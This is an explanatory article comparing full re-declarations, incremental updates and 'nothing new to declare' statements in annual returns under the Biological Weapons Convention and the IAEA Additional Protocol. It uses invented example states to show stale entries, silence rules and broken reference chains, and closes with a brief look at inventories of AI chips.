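# Full re-declaration versus "nothing new to declare" in annual treaty returns

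## What a periodic return is and the three ways to file one

A periodic return is a document that a state files at fixed intervals, usually once a year, to tell a treaty body or the treaty's other members what it holds and does in the field the treaty governs. For example, a state may list its high-security biological laboratories in one return and describe every building on its nuclear sites in another. The word "return" covers what diplomats also call declarations, reports or submissions. Much of the content stays the same from year to year, so the people who design these systems must decide whether a state has to write everything out again each time, may report only what has changed, or may simply state that nothing has.

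The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. They have exchanged yearly returns since 1987, but the convention has no inspectors to check them.

The Additional Protocol supplements the basic agreement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. States that accept it declare much more about their nuclear activities, and IAEA inspectors may visit the places they declare. The notice period is 24 hours, according to the US Department of Energy.

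The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare, among other things, civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. Its implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects some of those plants.

### Who files, who reads, and why every year

The state files the return, but laboratories, mines and factories have the information that goes into it. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, each CWC member must set up a National Authority as its point of contact. BWC members name a contact point for the same work. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) gives a typical calendar for that official: a meeting of ministries in January, reminders in early February, a consolidated draft by mid-March and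 a finished return by the deadline of 15 April. The official has probably never seen most of the laboratories, and the return is compiled from the answers institutions send to ministries.

The amount of checking before a return is filed varies a good deal. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016) describes one national authority that sends each institution its final text from the previous year to update, and another whose staff visit every facility each year before filing.

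Returns under the BWC go to a small UN unit in Geneva, which passes them on to the other member states, but it is unclear how those states use them. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *What reporting requirements do we need for the BWC?* (2011), an online discussion among specialists, the researcher Filippa Lentzos wrote that little was known about this. Ralf Trapp, who had worked at the OPCW, noted in the same discussion that only 14 of the 71 states that filed in 2010 had agreed to place their returns on the unit's website. More states file now, but CBW Events, which publishes accounts of the convention's meetings, suggested in 2025 that uncertainty about what the system achieves may still deter some states from filing. BWC members have also set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with a mandate that includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to its *Draft final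 report of the Working Group* (2025).

IAEA staff compare each return with earlier ones and with information from other sources, and ask the government about anything that does not fit. Under the CWC's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, OPCW staff choose which declared plants to inspect and give other members the list of declared plants on request.

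All these readers want a fresh return because the old one goes out of date. A yearly update under the Additional Protocol covers one calendar year and is due by 15 May of the next. If a state files on the last permitted day, then just before the following deadline the IAEA's latest yearly update describes the state's position on a 31 December sixteen and a half months earlier. Repeated returns also let readers compare one year with another. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) lists three uses for the information: making a state's programme more transparent, checking the information against other sources, such as procurement records and environmental samples, and planning inspections.

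BWC returns have a more modest aim. The convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange them in order to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

Periodic returns need not be annual. In the 2011 discussion, the Hamburg Research Group for Biological Arms Control proposed that a country with little or no biotechnology should make a basic statement every five years and report more as its capabilities grow.

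### The vocabulary

A state's first complete declaration is its *baseline*, and later returns refer back to it. CWC members must submit theirs within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for them, and states under the Additional Protocol have 180 days. A baseline consists of *entries*. An entry is one line of a return and describes one thing, such as a laboratory, a building or a data centre.

After the baseline, a state can file in three ways. In a *full re-declaration*, it sets out every entry again, changed or not. In an *incremental update*, it sets out only the entries that have changed since the last return. In a *no-change statement*, it affirms that its earlier declaration still holds. A BWC member does this with a tick under "Nothing new to declare", and a state under the Additional Protocol does it with the words "No Change".

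A no-change statement is easy to confuse with a *nil return*, in which a state affirms that it has nothing of the kind in question. The standard wording for a nil return on the BWC cover form, "Nothing to declare", is only one word shorter than "Nothing new to declare". A reader can understand a nil return on its own, but a no-change statement refers to an earlier document, which the reader has to find, and it carries forward any errors in that document. A blank is more ambiguous than either, since it might mean that the state has nothing, that nothing has changed, or that somebody forgot, so the UN guide tells officials to write the words out.

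A return needs a *silence rule*, which sets what the reader must assume about an entry that the return does not mention. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA assumes that the earlier entry is still valid. For a full re-declaration, the natural rule is that leaving an item out declares it gone, because the state has set out everything again.

One treaty can use more than one method. Under the CWC, plants that handle more than set amounts of certain listed chemicals must restate their name, address, activities and capacity every year, along with the quantities involved. For the much broader class of ordinary chemical plants, the treaty's Verification Annex requires states to provide each year only "the information necessary to update the list".

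### Five laboratories over two years

Suppose a state called Arvenia joins a treaty whose members declare every laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens. Arvenia has five, and its baseline describes them as of the end of 2023. Nothing changes at the laboratories during 2024. In June 2025 the Cedar laboratory closes, and in September the Dunmore laboratory switches from veterinary vaccines to research on defence against biological weapons.

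For its 2024 return, Arvenia can file a full re-declaration that repeats the same five lines. An incremental update would be empty, so the alternative is a one-sentence no-change statement. A reader who still has the baseline learns the same thing either way.

For 2025 the methods come apart:

| Laboratory | Baseline (end of 2023) | Full re-declaration for 2025 | Incremental update for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
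| Alder | Human virus diagnostics | Human virus diagnostics | |
| Birch | Plant diseases | Plant diseases | |
| Cedar | Toxin research | | Closed, June 2025 |
| Dunmore | Veterinary vaccines | Biological defence research | Biological defence research since September 2025 |
| Elm | Tuberculosis research | Tuberculosis research | |

The empty cells matter most. The incremental update omits Alder because Alder is still there and unchanged, while the full re-declaration omits Cedar because Cedar is gone. A reader who mistook the two-line update for a complete list would conclude that three working laboratories had vanished, and one who mistook the four-line list for an update would think that Cedar was still open. A no-change statement is not available for 2025 because a single change among the five entries would make it false.

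The full re-declaration can be read alone because it lists Arvenia's four laboratories and describes what they do. But a reader can discover Cedar's closure only by comparing the return with an older one, and even then the date is missing. The incremental update reports both events directly, but to work out how many laboratories Arvenia has, the reader must start from the baseline, note that nothing changed in 2024, remove Cedar and amend Dunmore. If one return in that chain is missing or contains a mistake, the count may be wrong.

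Suppose nobody told the ministry that Cedar had closed. An official who prepares a full re-declaration by *copying forward*, which means refiling last year's text without checking it against the facts, will declare Cedar as a working laboratory. An official who prepares an incremental update will leave Cedar out, so under the IAEA's silence rule it will remain declared as open. An official who files a no-change statement will make the same error by ticking one box. All three returns leave a *stale entry*, one that was once true and that nobody has corrected since it stopped being true.

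The opposite fault is a *spurious change*, a difference between two returns that comes from wording or typing rather than from any real change. If a new official writes "Elm Institute" where the old one wrote "Elm Laboratory", a reader comparing the two lists may look for a sixth institution that doesn't exist. A full re-declaration leaves more room for this because people write more lines. The remedy for both faults is a *physical count*, which means visiting the five addresses, checking the items themselves, and making or correcting the return to match.

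### Correctness and completeness

A careful count at those five addresses can show whether the return is correct, but not whether it is complete. A return is *correct* if what the state declares in it is true, and *complete* if it contains everything the state should have declared. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same terms when it explains that IAEA inspectors visit American sites to check that declarations are "correct and complete".

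Arvenia's four-line return for 2025 is correct if Alder, Birch, Dunmore and Elm exist and do what Arvenia has declared. It is complete only if Arvenia has no other laboratory. Suppose there is another at Fenwick, and Arvenia left it out of the baseline. Fenwick would then be missing from both the full re-declaration and the incremental update. The silence rule does not help, because it applies only to entries that the state once made. The no-change statement would be as false as the baseline. Arvenia's returns would be word for word the same whether or not Fenwick existed, so no format can by itself reveal a site that the state never declared.

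Such a gap can be an honest mistake, since a ministry that has never heard of Fenwick will leave it out. The IAEA's 2016 guide warns that many researchers may regard their work as basic science, which states need not declare under the Additional Protocol. It advises national authorities to search open sources and to contact organisations that hold no nuclear licence.

Iraq is a famous example of the deliberate case. After the 1991 Gulf War, according to a 2002 notice in the US Federal Register, inspectors established that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme at locations outside IAEA safeguards. Its declared sites were under inspection the whole time. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the basic safeguards agreement covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material on paper,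 but in practice the IAEA can inspect only what the government has declared. In *IAEA Safeguards* (2008), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, traces the 1997 Additional Protocol directly to the discovery of Iraq's programme.

Information from outside the return, such as a satellite image, an export record or a trace of uranium on a swab, can expose a Fenwick. The return is still useful because someone can check a building in a photograph against its list. If the building is missing, the government has to explain why, and the IAEA may then ask for access to the undeclared location under the Additional Protocol.

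BWC members have no such procedure. The Hamburg group probably overstated the case in the 2011 discussion when it argued that, without verification, states have no incentive to supply complete and correct data. Trapp reported in the same discussion that some CWC members read one another's declarations and raise doubts privately, and BWC members can do the same under their own treaty. But the answer goes to the state that asked, and other members may never learn of the exchange.

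### Why the choice matters for AI chips

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would have states file periodic inventories of AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run large models, and of the data centres that house them. Arvenia's list changed only twice in two years, but a large data centre may receive, move, scrap or resell chips every week. If each chip is an entry, a no-change statement will almost never be true, an incremental update may run to thousands of lines, and somebody must count the chips for a full re-declaration to be more than a copy of last year's spreadsheet. If each data centre is an entry, the list is short and stable, but the state can truthfully report "no change" while the number of chips inside doubles. An undeclared data centre poses the same problem as Fenwick.

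## The "nothing new to declare" box in Biological Weapons Convention returns

BWC members exchanged returns for several years before they added a "nothing new to declare" box to the forms. They agreed on the exchange in 1986 at the second of the review conferences they hold about every five years, and called its parts confidence-building measures. The four original measures were to share data on high-security laboratories, report unusual outbreaks of disease, encourage scientists to publish their research and promote contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 states met in spring 1987 to work out the details and wrote standard forms for three of the four measures, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the UN unit that now handles the returns.

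The Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) contains three new measures, agreed in September 1991, under which members declare their laws on biological weapons, their past weapons and defence programmes, and the factories that make human vaccines. Members also agreed to describe their current biological defence programmes in some detail. To make reporting easier, they added a cover page of tick boxes in front of all the forms.

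The member states gave a single purpose for the whole package, to promote participation and strengthen the exchange of information. The cover page of tick boxes was presumably meant to promote participation, since it mostly saves work. Members are supposed to file every year, even if only to state that they have nothing, or nothing new, to declare. A state whose laboratories and laws have not changed can do this with a few ticks.

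### Filling in the cover page

Officials sometimes call the cover page "Form 0", because the forms behind it have letters. The 1991 version had a row for each form or part of a form, and two columns to tick, "Nothing to declare" and "Nothing new to declare". The version in the UN guide has nine rows, four for the parts of Form A (laboratories and biological defence) and one each for Forms B (outbreaks), C (publication of research), E (laws), F (past programmes) and G (vaccine factories). Members dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011.

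The newer version also has a third column, "Year of last declaration if nothing new to declare". Only the 2011 review conference has revised the forms since 1991, so the column must date from then. For twenty years, therefore, a state could tick "Nothing new to declare" without saying which earlier return to consult.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs advises officials to complete the cover page last, once they have finished the forms behind it, and to mark each row as follows:

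| What the state has to report on a form | Mark on the cover page | What else to write |
|---|---|---|
| It has nothing of the kind | Tick "Nothing to declare" | "Nothing to declare" on the form itself |
| Its earlier information still holds | Tick "Nothing new to declare" and enter the year of the last declaration | "Nothing new to declare" on the form itself |
| It has new information or changes | Leave every box in the row empty | Where the changes are, if the state wishes |

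The guide has no formal status, and states are free to fill in the page in other ways.

Each tick covers a whole row, so a state with a change at even one vaccine factory cannot tick the box for Form G. The guide advises states in that position to take last year's form, amend the entry that changed, note any closures and check the other entries. The result is close to a full re-declaration of that form. In the same year the state can file a nil return on biological defence and a no-change statement on its laws, so one BWC return may combine several methods.

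Making sure a no-change statement is true also takes some work. The guide includes sample letters for requesting information from ministries well before the April deadline, partly because ministries may need time to check that there is nothing to amend. The cover page has no place to record whether anyone checked, so a reader cannot tell from the tick whether the official wrote to every laboratory in the country or to none.

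The box suits Form F, which concerns the past, so "nothing new" will often be accurate, although newly opened archives may, according to the guide, change what a government knows about its own history. It suits Form B poorly because that form covers outbreaks during the year, so the previous year's answer does not carry over. A state that ticks "Nothing new to declare" on Form B may mean that it had no unusual outbreak, or that its outbreak reports are still at the web address it gave before.

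### Following the year back

The year on the cover page should lead a reader to the return that holds the information. Suppose that Belmora, another invented state, has filed these returns on its vaccine factories:

| Return filed in | Form G | Year entered on the cover page |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Describes one factory | |
| 2019 | Describes two factories | |
| 2020 | "Nothing new to declare" | 2019 |
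| 2021 | "Nothing new to declare" | 2020 |
| 2022 | No return | |
| 2023 | "Nothing new to declare" | 2021 |
| 2024 | "Nothing new to declare" | 2023 |

A reader who starts with the 2024 return goes to 2023, then 2021, then 2020, and finally 2019, where the two factories appear. The reader needs five documents, but would have needed only two if the official who wrote the returns had entered 2019 every time. The official has not clearly broken any rule, because "last declaration" can mean either the last return in which Belmora described its factories or the last return it filed.

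The description at the end of the chain is also a year older than its date suggests, because a return covers the previous calendar year. The 2019 return describes Belmora's factories in 2018. The only information about later years is four statements that nothing has changed, and the 2023 statement has to cover two years because Belmora missed a return.

A different reading of the column causes a worse error. Suppose the official who prepared the 2024 return had entered "2018", meaning the year covered by the 2019 return. The reader opens the return filed in 2018, finds one factory and looks no further. Belmora declared its second factory correctly and on time, but the reader now believes it has only one, and would find nothing in either document to suggest otherwise.

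Real chains can be messier than this one. The guide allows a state to file what it has by the deadline and send the rest later as an addendum, so a single year on the cover page may refer to two documents. Until 2006 the UN printed each year's returns in one volume, typically of more than 1,000 pages, and issued late returns separately.

Governments can at least read all of these documents on the UN unit's online platform, which holds every return since 1987. Most states keep their returns closed to other readers. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that only 31 of the 104 returns filed in 2023 were public. If Belmora published its 2024 return but kept its 2019 return closed, a researcher outside government would learn that the factories had not changed, but not what they were.

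Language is another obstacle. States may file in any of the UN's six official languages, and the UN unit has no budget for translation. Of the 437 returns filed from 2017 to 2021, 67 per cent were in English and roughly a tenth each were in Spanish, French and Russian. One person whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed recalled estimates that translating every return by hand would cost about one million US dollars a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. In March 2024 the unit added automatic translation to its platform, but it works only on public returns because it relies on outside software. Governments therefore have to make their own translations of the closed returns, which only they may read.

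### The empty box

An empty row on the cover page should mean that the state has provided information on the corresponding form. But the official may also have forgotten to fill in the row, so a reader has to open the form to check.

If there is text on the form, the state has declared something, but the reader may have to compare the form line by line with an older one to find out what is new, because the guide makes pointing out changes optional. If the form is also blank or missing, the reader cannot tell what the state meant, because neither the cover page nor the guide's instructions for it include a rule for interpreting silence.

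A third box for "new or changed information on this form" would remove much of the ambiguity. Every row would then need a tick, so the UN unit could ask about any unticked row without judging the content of the return.

The two existing boxes overlap as well. A country that has never had a vaccine factory can truthfully tick "Nothing to declare" every year or, from the second year on, "Nothing new to declare". The guide's instructions favour the first answer. A reader who sees the second has to check an earlier return to learn that the country had no factories to declare.

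These differences make the basic participation statistics in the UN unit's annual reports less reliable, because the unit takes them from the ticks on the cover page. In its history of the measures, the unit reported that states complete the page in different ways, for example in how they use the "nothing new to declare" box. It added that Form A, part 1 asks two questions but has only one row on the cover page. The first question asks about laboratories at the highest level of containment, and the second asks states that have none to give the highest level they do have. For those states, a tick under "Nothing to declare" would be right for the first question but wrong for the second.

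According to the unit, this makes it hard to prepare an accurate data set, although it did not say how many returns were affected. Its staff could correct many of the errors by reading the forms behind the cover page, but members have not given them a mandate to analyse the returns' contents. A member that wants to know how many states have no biological defence programme has to read the returns itself.

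### What officials think of the returns

Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked people who write and read the returns what they thought of them. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Of the 53, 38 worked on or with national delegations to the BWC and 15 were independent experts. In 22 of the interviews, at least one person had helped to compile a return. The team sorted the answers into 73 themes and focused on those that came up in at least ten interviews or much more often with one group than the other, along with some they had judged important beforehand.

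Many interviewees worried that returns contain false information or leave things out. Several thought states declare only what they want to, and others doubted that a state would report anything incriminating. But interviewees also gave innocent explanations for errors and gaps. Governments differ on what counts as biological defence, key terms change meaning in translation, and a small office may not have time to check what the ministries send it. No one has the job of reviewing a return and asking the state about it, so a reader who notices a gap often cannot tell whether it is deliberate.

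Several delegations in the study said that, after their first return, they begin with the previous year's text and update it where necessary, because this takes less effort than starting with blank forms. The UN guide recommends this practice. It differs from copying forward only in that someone checks with the laboratories before the official resubmits the text.

Interviewees gave fairly consistent accounts of how governments use the returns. Even wealthy governments lack the staff to read every return. They may read those from neighbours, countries with similar capabilities or states they already suspect, and sometimes only particular forms. For most states, it therefore seems unlikely that anyone regularly traces a "nothing new" entry back to the earlier declaration it relies on. A few delegations had raised questions directly with other governments. Many interviewees wanted a regular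 way to do this, but feared that it would feel like an audit and discourage states from filing.

Several delegations also valued the returns because collecting the information had helped them find out what their own country was doing and whom to call in other ministries. An official who ticks "Nothing new to declare" without asking anybody saves time but loses this benefit.

The sample leans towards states that take the system seriously. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly, and about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The researchers did not judge whether the opinions they recorded were right. Their study is good evidence that people close to the system doubt the returns and make little use of them, but interviews cannot show how many returns contain errors or how many "nothing new" statements are false.

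### Attempts to change the form

The United States proposed a more user-friendly cover page at a meeting of experts in Geneva in August 2018. BWPP's *A day of national implementation in MX3, a look toward to MX4* (2018) records that the American delegation also recommended an informal working group on the returns. The proposals would also have clarified that the question about biological defence covers civilian as well as military programmes, and asked states to describe briefly how they carry out the treaty at home. The Americans wanted members to refine the existing forms without adding much work for the states filling them in.

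At the meeting the UN unit also presented a new electronic filing system. Around the same time it suggested technical adjustments to the forms. In its 2022 history it invited members to consider a revised cover page at their next review conference. By then the members had held three years of meetings on this and other subjects without reaching consensus on any outcome.

Most plans to improve the returns involve a trade-off. Simpler forms may produce less valuable information, and longer ones may reduce the number of states that file, as Richard Guthrie explains in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025). A clearer cover page largely avoids this problem, since it would ask states for almost nothing new and save readers some work.

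The obstacle is more likely political. Shearer and colleagues report that many states want to strengthen the treaty as a whole, and that some people believe progress on the returns would set back efforts to achieve binding verification. Changes to the forms would probably need consensus, so even a small repair can become part of that argument.

Under the other main proposal, the "step-by-step" approach, a state that has never filed, or struggles to, submits one or two forms in the first year and adds others later. Members discussed the idea in 2012 and 2013 and agreed that a "less than perfect" first return should have no negative consequences. *Step-by-Step Approach to CBM Participation* (2017), by Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Malaysia, the Republic of Korea and Switzerland, contains sample timetables. In one, a state files only Form E, on its laws, in the first year. In the second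 year it adds Forms A and F and updates Form E, and in the third it files the rest.

The seven governments put Form E first because the work on it brings together the ministries whose help the state will need later. Form A contains more sensitive information, so defence officials get an extra year to decide what they can disclose. The governments consider one form better than none.

The approach creates a problem on the cover page that the paper does not solve. In the first year of that timetable, the state submits only Form E. It cannot truthfully tick "Nothing to declare" for its vaccine factories if it has not yet asked about them, and it cannot tick "Nothing new to declare" because it has no earlier declaration to refer to. It therefore leaves the other rows empty, but under the guide's rule an empty row means that there is information on the form. The cover page has no mark for "not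 yet collected", though a state can explain the gap in a note, and the paper encourages states to share their situation with other members.

The step-by-step approach does not need a formal decision, because states can already file incomplete returns. It has met less resistance in the working group on strengthening the convention, which members set up in 2022, and delegates supported it when the group discussed the returns in December 2024. According to CBW Events' *Fifth Session, second day* (2024), the Swiss and Peruvian diplomats who led the talks also asked how to make better use of the returns. The UN unit might assess them quantitatively, members might review one another's returns regularly, or they might agree on a way to clear up questions. Any of these would cost money or staff time. Together they would address much of what Shearer's interviewees complained about, and a reviewer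 working through a chain of "nothing new" statements would soon find any break in it.

By August 2025 the chair's draft text included support for the step-by-step approach, a training programme and a better electronic platform. For the forms themselves, it included only a process to discuss possible changes. Guthrie noted that there had been few specific proposals. Russia wanted states to report factories that make animal vaccines and military biomedical work they carry out in other countries. This would add to the returns without fixing the problems with the cover page.

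The group was still negotiating in 2026. CBW Events (2026) reports that delegates considered a new paragraph on improving the returns in February, but disagreed about whether it should list past proposals, and that a facilitator from Peru offered a text at the August session that tried to balance changes to the returns against voluntary measures. Delegates were also having trouble turning passages they had settled informally into formally agreed text, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026).

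The next review conference is due in 2027. Shearer and colleagues doubted that the working group would have time to draft new forms before then, and suggested that members set up a separate group for the task between 2028 and 2031.

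## Entry-by-entry updates under the IAEA Additional Protocol

Under the Additional Protocol, a state files only the entries that have changed, whereas a BWC member reporting a change at one vaccine factory normally resubmits the whole form on such factories. The IAEA can interpret these partial returns because each entry keeps its own number and the agency has announced in advance what it will assume about omitted entries.

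Both arrangements come from the IAEA's 2004 guidelines. Only the protocol is binding, but almost every state that filed before 2004 had followed the earlier version of the guidelines, which the IAEA issued in August 1997, three months after its governing board approved the model protocol. IAEA staff began collecting problems and suggestions on each article in 2002, and they finished the revision after meeting national officials in London in October 2003.

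A baseline under the protocol covers eight subjects, including mines, research, ten-year plans and the buildings on nuclear sites. The state files a separate declaration on each subject, and one for every site. The IAEA calls each numbered part of a return a "declaration", so one yearly return may contain ten.

### A first year of filing

The guidelines contain a worked example about an invented country, Ruritania, where the protocol takes effect on 30 April 2001. Ruritania has two nuclear sites, a research centre and a power station. These are its first deadlines:

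| Due | What Ruritania files | Declaration numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2001 | Exports from 30 April to the end of June | 1 |
| 27 October 2001 | Baseline on eight subjects | 2 to 10 |
| 29 November 2001 | Exports from July to September | 11 |
| 1 March 2002 | Exports from October to December | 12 |
| 15 May 2002 | First yearly update | 13 to 22 |

An export report comes first because it is due before the baseline. States report exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Ruritania lists three lasers and 34 tonnes of very pure graphite in declaration 1. It exports nothing on the list from July to September but still files declaration 11, with "Nothing to declare" in the header and no entries. Each quarter's exports are new events, like the disease outbreaks on the BWC's Form B, so the previous answer cannot carry over. The IAEA asks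 for a nil return every time, which avoids the ambiguity of a "Nothing new to declare" tick on Form B.

States must file the yearly update by 15 May even if nothing has changed, in which case the update must say so. The IAEA's 2016 guide includes a reminder of this in capital letters under its table of deadlines. A state may therefore leave a single unchanged building out of its update, but not a whole site or subject.

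Some states wait a long time before their first annual update is due. If 31 December falls within the 180 days a state has to prepare its baseline, the IAEA suggests that the state describe its position on that day. A country whose protocol took effect on 1 September 2025 could date its baseline 31 December 2025, and its first annual update would be due on 15 May 2027.

### Numbers and references

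Ruritania numbers its declarations in a single sequence, whatever their subject, and numbers the entries within each declaration from 1. Entry 21 of declaration 3 is 3-21, and no other entry should ever have that label. Each declaration's header gives the period it covers, and the information should be valid on the last day of that period.

When something changes, the state files the affected entry again in full, as a new entry with a new number. It writes the old entry's number in the "Ref." column to show which entry is being updated. For a no-change statement or a nil return, the state files no entries and only writes "No Change" or "Nothing to Declare" in the header.

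The silence rule, which keeps unmentioned entries in force, does most of the work in Ruritania's first update:

| Subject | Baseline | First update | Baseline entries not restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that the state backs | No. 2, 5 entries | No. 13, 3 entries | 2 |
| Buildings at the research centre | No. 3, 26 entries | No. 14, 1 entry | 25 |
| Buildings at the power station | No. 4, 13 entries | No. 15, "No change" | 13 |
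| Making of sensitive equipment and materials | No. 5, 4 entries | No. 16, 2 entries | 3 |
| Uranium and thorium mines and ore plants | No. 6, 9 entries | No. 17, 2 entries | 7 |
| Stocks of unrefined uranium and thorium | No. 7, 6 entries | No. 18, 6 entries | 0 |
| Material exempt from the usual safeguards | No. 8, 5 entries | No. 19, 1 entry | 4 |
| Ten-year plans | No. 9, 4 entries | No. 20, 1 entry | 3 |
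| Private research | No. 10, 3 entries | No. 21, "No changes" | 3 |

The baseline has 75 entries, and the update has 16 on the same subjects. (Ruritania also reports some events, such as uranium shipments and a waste transfer, that have no earlier entry to update.) The update leaves 60 of the 75 baseline entries unchanged. A no-change statement covers 16 of those 60, and the other 44 stand only because the IAEA assumes they do.

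How much entry-by-entry updates save depends on what is being declared. Buildings rarely change, so one entry is enough for a site with 26 buildings. But because stocks change all the time, Ruritania has to refile all six of its entries on unrefined uranium and thorium, which amounts to a full re-declaration, even though no stock has changed by more than 10 tonnes. States keep much more detailed accounts of refined material under their basic safeguards agreements.

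### Rebuilding the current picture

Suppose a reader wants to know what was on the research centre's site at the end of 2001. The steps are:

1. Open declaration 3, which describes 26 buildings and other structures, from a small uranium enrichment plant to the cafeteria and four security gates.
2. Look for later declarations on the same site. There is only one, declaration 14.
3. Read the references on its single entry, which are 3-21, 2-1 and 5-1. Only 3-21 belongs to the declaration of the site's buildings, so that is the entry to replace.
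4. Put the new text in place of 3-21 and keep the other 25 entries.

Entry 3-21 describes building RA-18, where staff develop enrichment technology and a company makes centrifuges. A government agency leases about a third of the space in the baseline and half in the update. References 2-1 and 5-1 lead to a laser project and the centrifuge company, both in the building. If the building changes again the next year, the new entry should refer to 14-1, and the reader will have one more reference to follow.

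A reference in this column can mean that the new entry replaces an earlier one or only that the two are related. In declaration 16, Ruritania reports that a company is building a set of hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. The entry refers to 3-3, the research reactor, because the reactor will supply some of the material. A reader who took this to mean "replaces" would wrongly delete a working reactor from the list.

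The same entry also corrects an omission in the baseline. Construction of the hot cells began in July 2001, and Ruritania's baseline describes its position on 1 October, so the project should already have been in declaration 5. The update does not mark it as a late addition, so readers will notice the omission only if they compare the dates.

It is easy to leave something out when filing a changed entry in full. The baseline entry on RA-18 has a note that managed access may apply in some areas, which means the state may limit what inspectors see in order to protect secrets. The new entry has no such note, perhaps because Ruritania no longer needs the restriction, or perhaps because the official who rewrote the entry forgot it.

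In declaration 13, on research, the new entry for one project is a single sentence about an extension to December 2003. It omits the funding and most of the purpose, so a reader who discards the baseline entry loses information that is still true. The entry on a fuel-making oven instead repeats the whole description and then adds the new information. This method is safer, and the IAEA's rule requires it.

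### Missing and faulty references

The examples in the IAEA's guidelines also contain clerical slips that show how a chain of updates can break. The baseline on mines ends with a national output of 90 tonnes of thorium. In the update, Ruritania reports that its only thorium plant has closed and gives a new national total of zero, without a reference to the old one. Under the silence rule, both totals stand. A person will see that the later figure replaces the earlier one, but a program that only follows references will keep both.

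The same baseline has two entries numbered 7. One is a fertiliser plant that can produce a tonne of uranium a year, and the other is the national uranium output of 250 tonnes. If Ruritania later files a change with the reference 6-7, the reader cannot tell from the number which entry has changed.

The version of declaration 3 formatted for electronic filing contains a third slip. It is numbered 1, the number already used for the export report. The entry on RA-18 has lost one of its references, and some descriptions are shorter, with "Physical protection services to the site" becoming "Physical protection". Anyone comparing the two versions would find several false changes at a site where nothing had happened.

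These mistakes matter little in a manual, but IAEA staff wrote these pages and reviewed them at length, so a small ministry working to a deadline will probably make similar mistakes in returns that do matter. For example, if Ruritania had transposed two digits and written 3-12 instead of 3-21, its new text on the enrichment building would have replaced the entry on the central stores, and the old text on the enrichment building would have stayed in force. The building number would reveal the mistake to anyone who checked it.

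The IAEA therefore advises national authorities to use the names that people on the site use for their buildings rather than invent new ones. It also recommends a fixed code for each site, since organisations change their names. A reader can then match an entry without a reference to the right building. Without a stable name, such an entry looks like a new building, and the research centre appears to have 27 structures when it has 26.

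### How an entry ends

An official is right to drop a finished project from a full re-declaration, but if they drop it from an incremental update, the IAEA will assume that the project continues. Under the guidelines, when research stops during the year, the state has to report it one last time, with its status as terminated.

If Ruritania cancels its oven project in August 2002, the return due in May 2003 should contain one more entry on the oven, which refers to the previous one and describes the work as over. From 2004 the state need not mention the oven again, because the silence rule preserves the statement that the project has ended.

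The guidelines have similar instructions for other subjects. A company that stops making listed equipment gets a final entry, and the state reports nothing more unless production restarts. A permanently closed mine appears once as closed, with a capacity of zero. When a plan for a new facility has advanced enough that the state must report it under other rules, the state should note this in the plan's entry and then omit the plan from later updates.

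The guidelines contain no such instruction for demolished buildings, although a demolition is a change that the state should report. If workers demolish the research centre's visitor centre (entry 3-16) and nobody informs the ministry, its entry will become stale, like the one for Arvenia's Cedar laboratory, whether the state reports other updates about the site or writes "No Change".

An example in the guidelines shows a better way to deal with buildings that leave a site. Ruritania had given the IAEA a boundary for the research centre that included three buildings where scientists once studied low-grade uranium ore, but it has since sold them to private companies. In a note attached to the baseline, the government explains the sale, describes the old work and adds that the new owners are willing to meet the IAEA. The note is not part of the declaration, but a reader with the old map can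 see from it why the buildings are no longer included.

A state cannot drop a whole site from its declarations in this way. A closed reactor still counts as a facility until the IAEA agrees that it has been decommissioned, so the state must keep declaring the site every year until then.

### Changes since 2004

In its 2016 guide, the IAEA still directed states to the 2004 guidelines for detailed instructions. The software has changed more. Officials can prepare declarations in Protocol Reporter, a free IAEA program that saves them in a format the agency's database can read. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) describes the third version, which the IAEA developed with the US Department of Energy and released in 2016. Laboratories and companies can now write their own entries in one mode of the program, while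 the national authority reviews and combines them in another. The new version can also import a state's data from the previous one and validate it.

According to Mayhew, in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, the lists of equipment and activities that states must declare did not change between 1997 and 2022, although the IAEA's board can amend them on the advice of a group of experts. The entry on reactor coolant pumps, for example, refers to an American engineering standard that has since been revised, so exporters may leave out pumps that meet only the newer standard. A state could then file a nil return in good faith for a quarter in which it had exported reactor pumps.

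### How the IAEA checks an update

If IAEA staff find something unclear in a new entry, they can use Article 2.c of the protocol to ask the state to explain it, a step the IAEA describes as routine. The protocol sets no deadline for the answer, so the IAEA indicates how urgent each request is. The answer becomes a declaration with its own number and a reference to the entry it explains or corrects.

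The IAEA can also ask about places that have never had an entry. In the Ruritanian example, it asks about locations near the two sites that might be connected with them. Ruritania replies in declaration 23 that one is a machine-tool factory 2.4 kilometres south of the research centre and that two others are warehouses for heavy casks carried by train. The silence rule doesn't apply to such places, so the IAEA has to notice them before it can ask.

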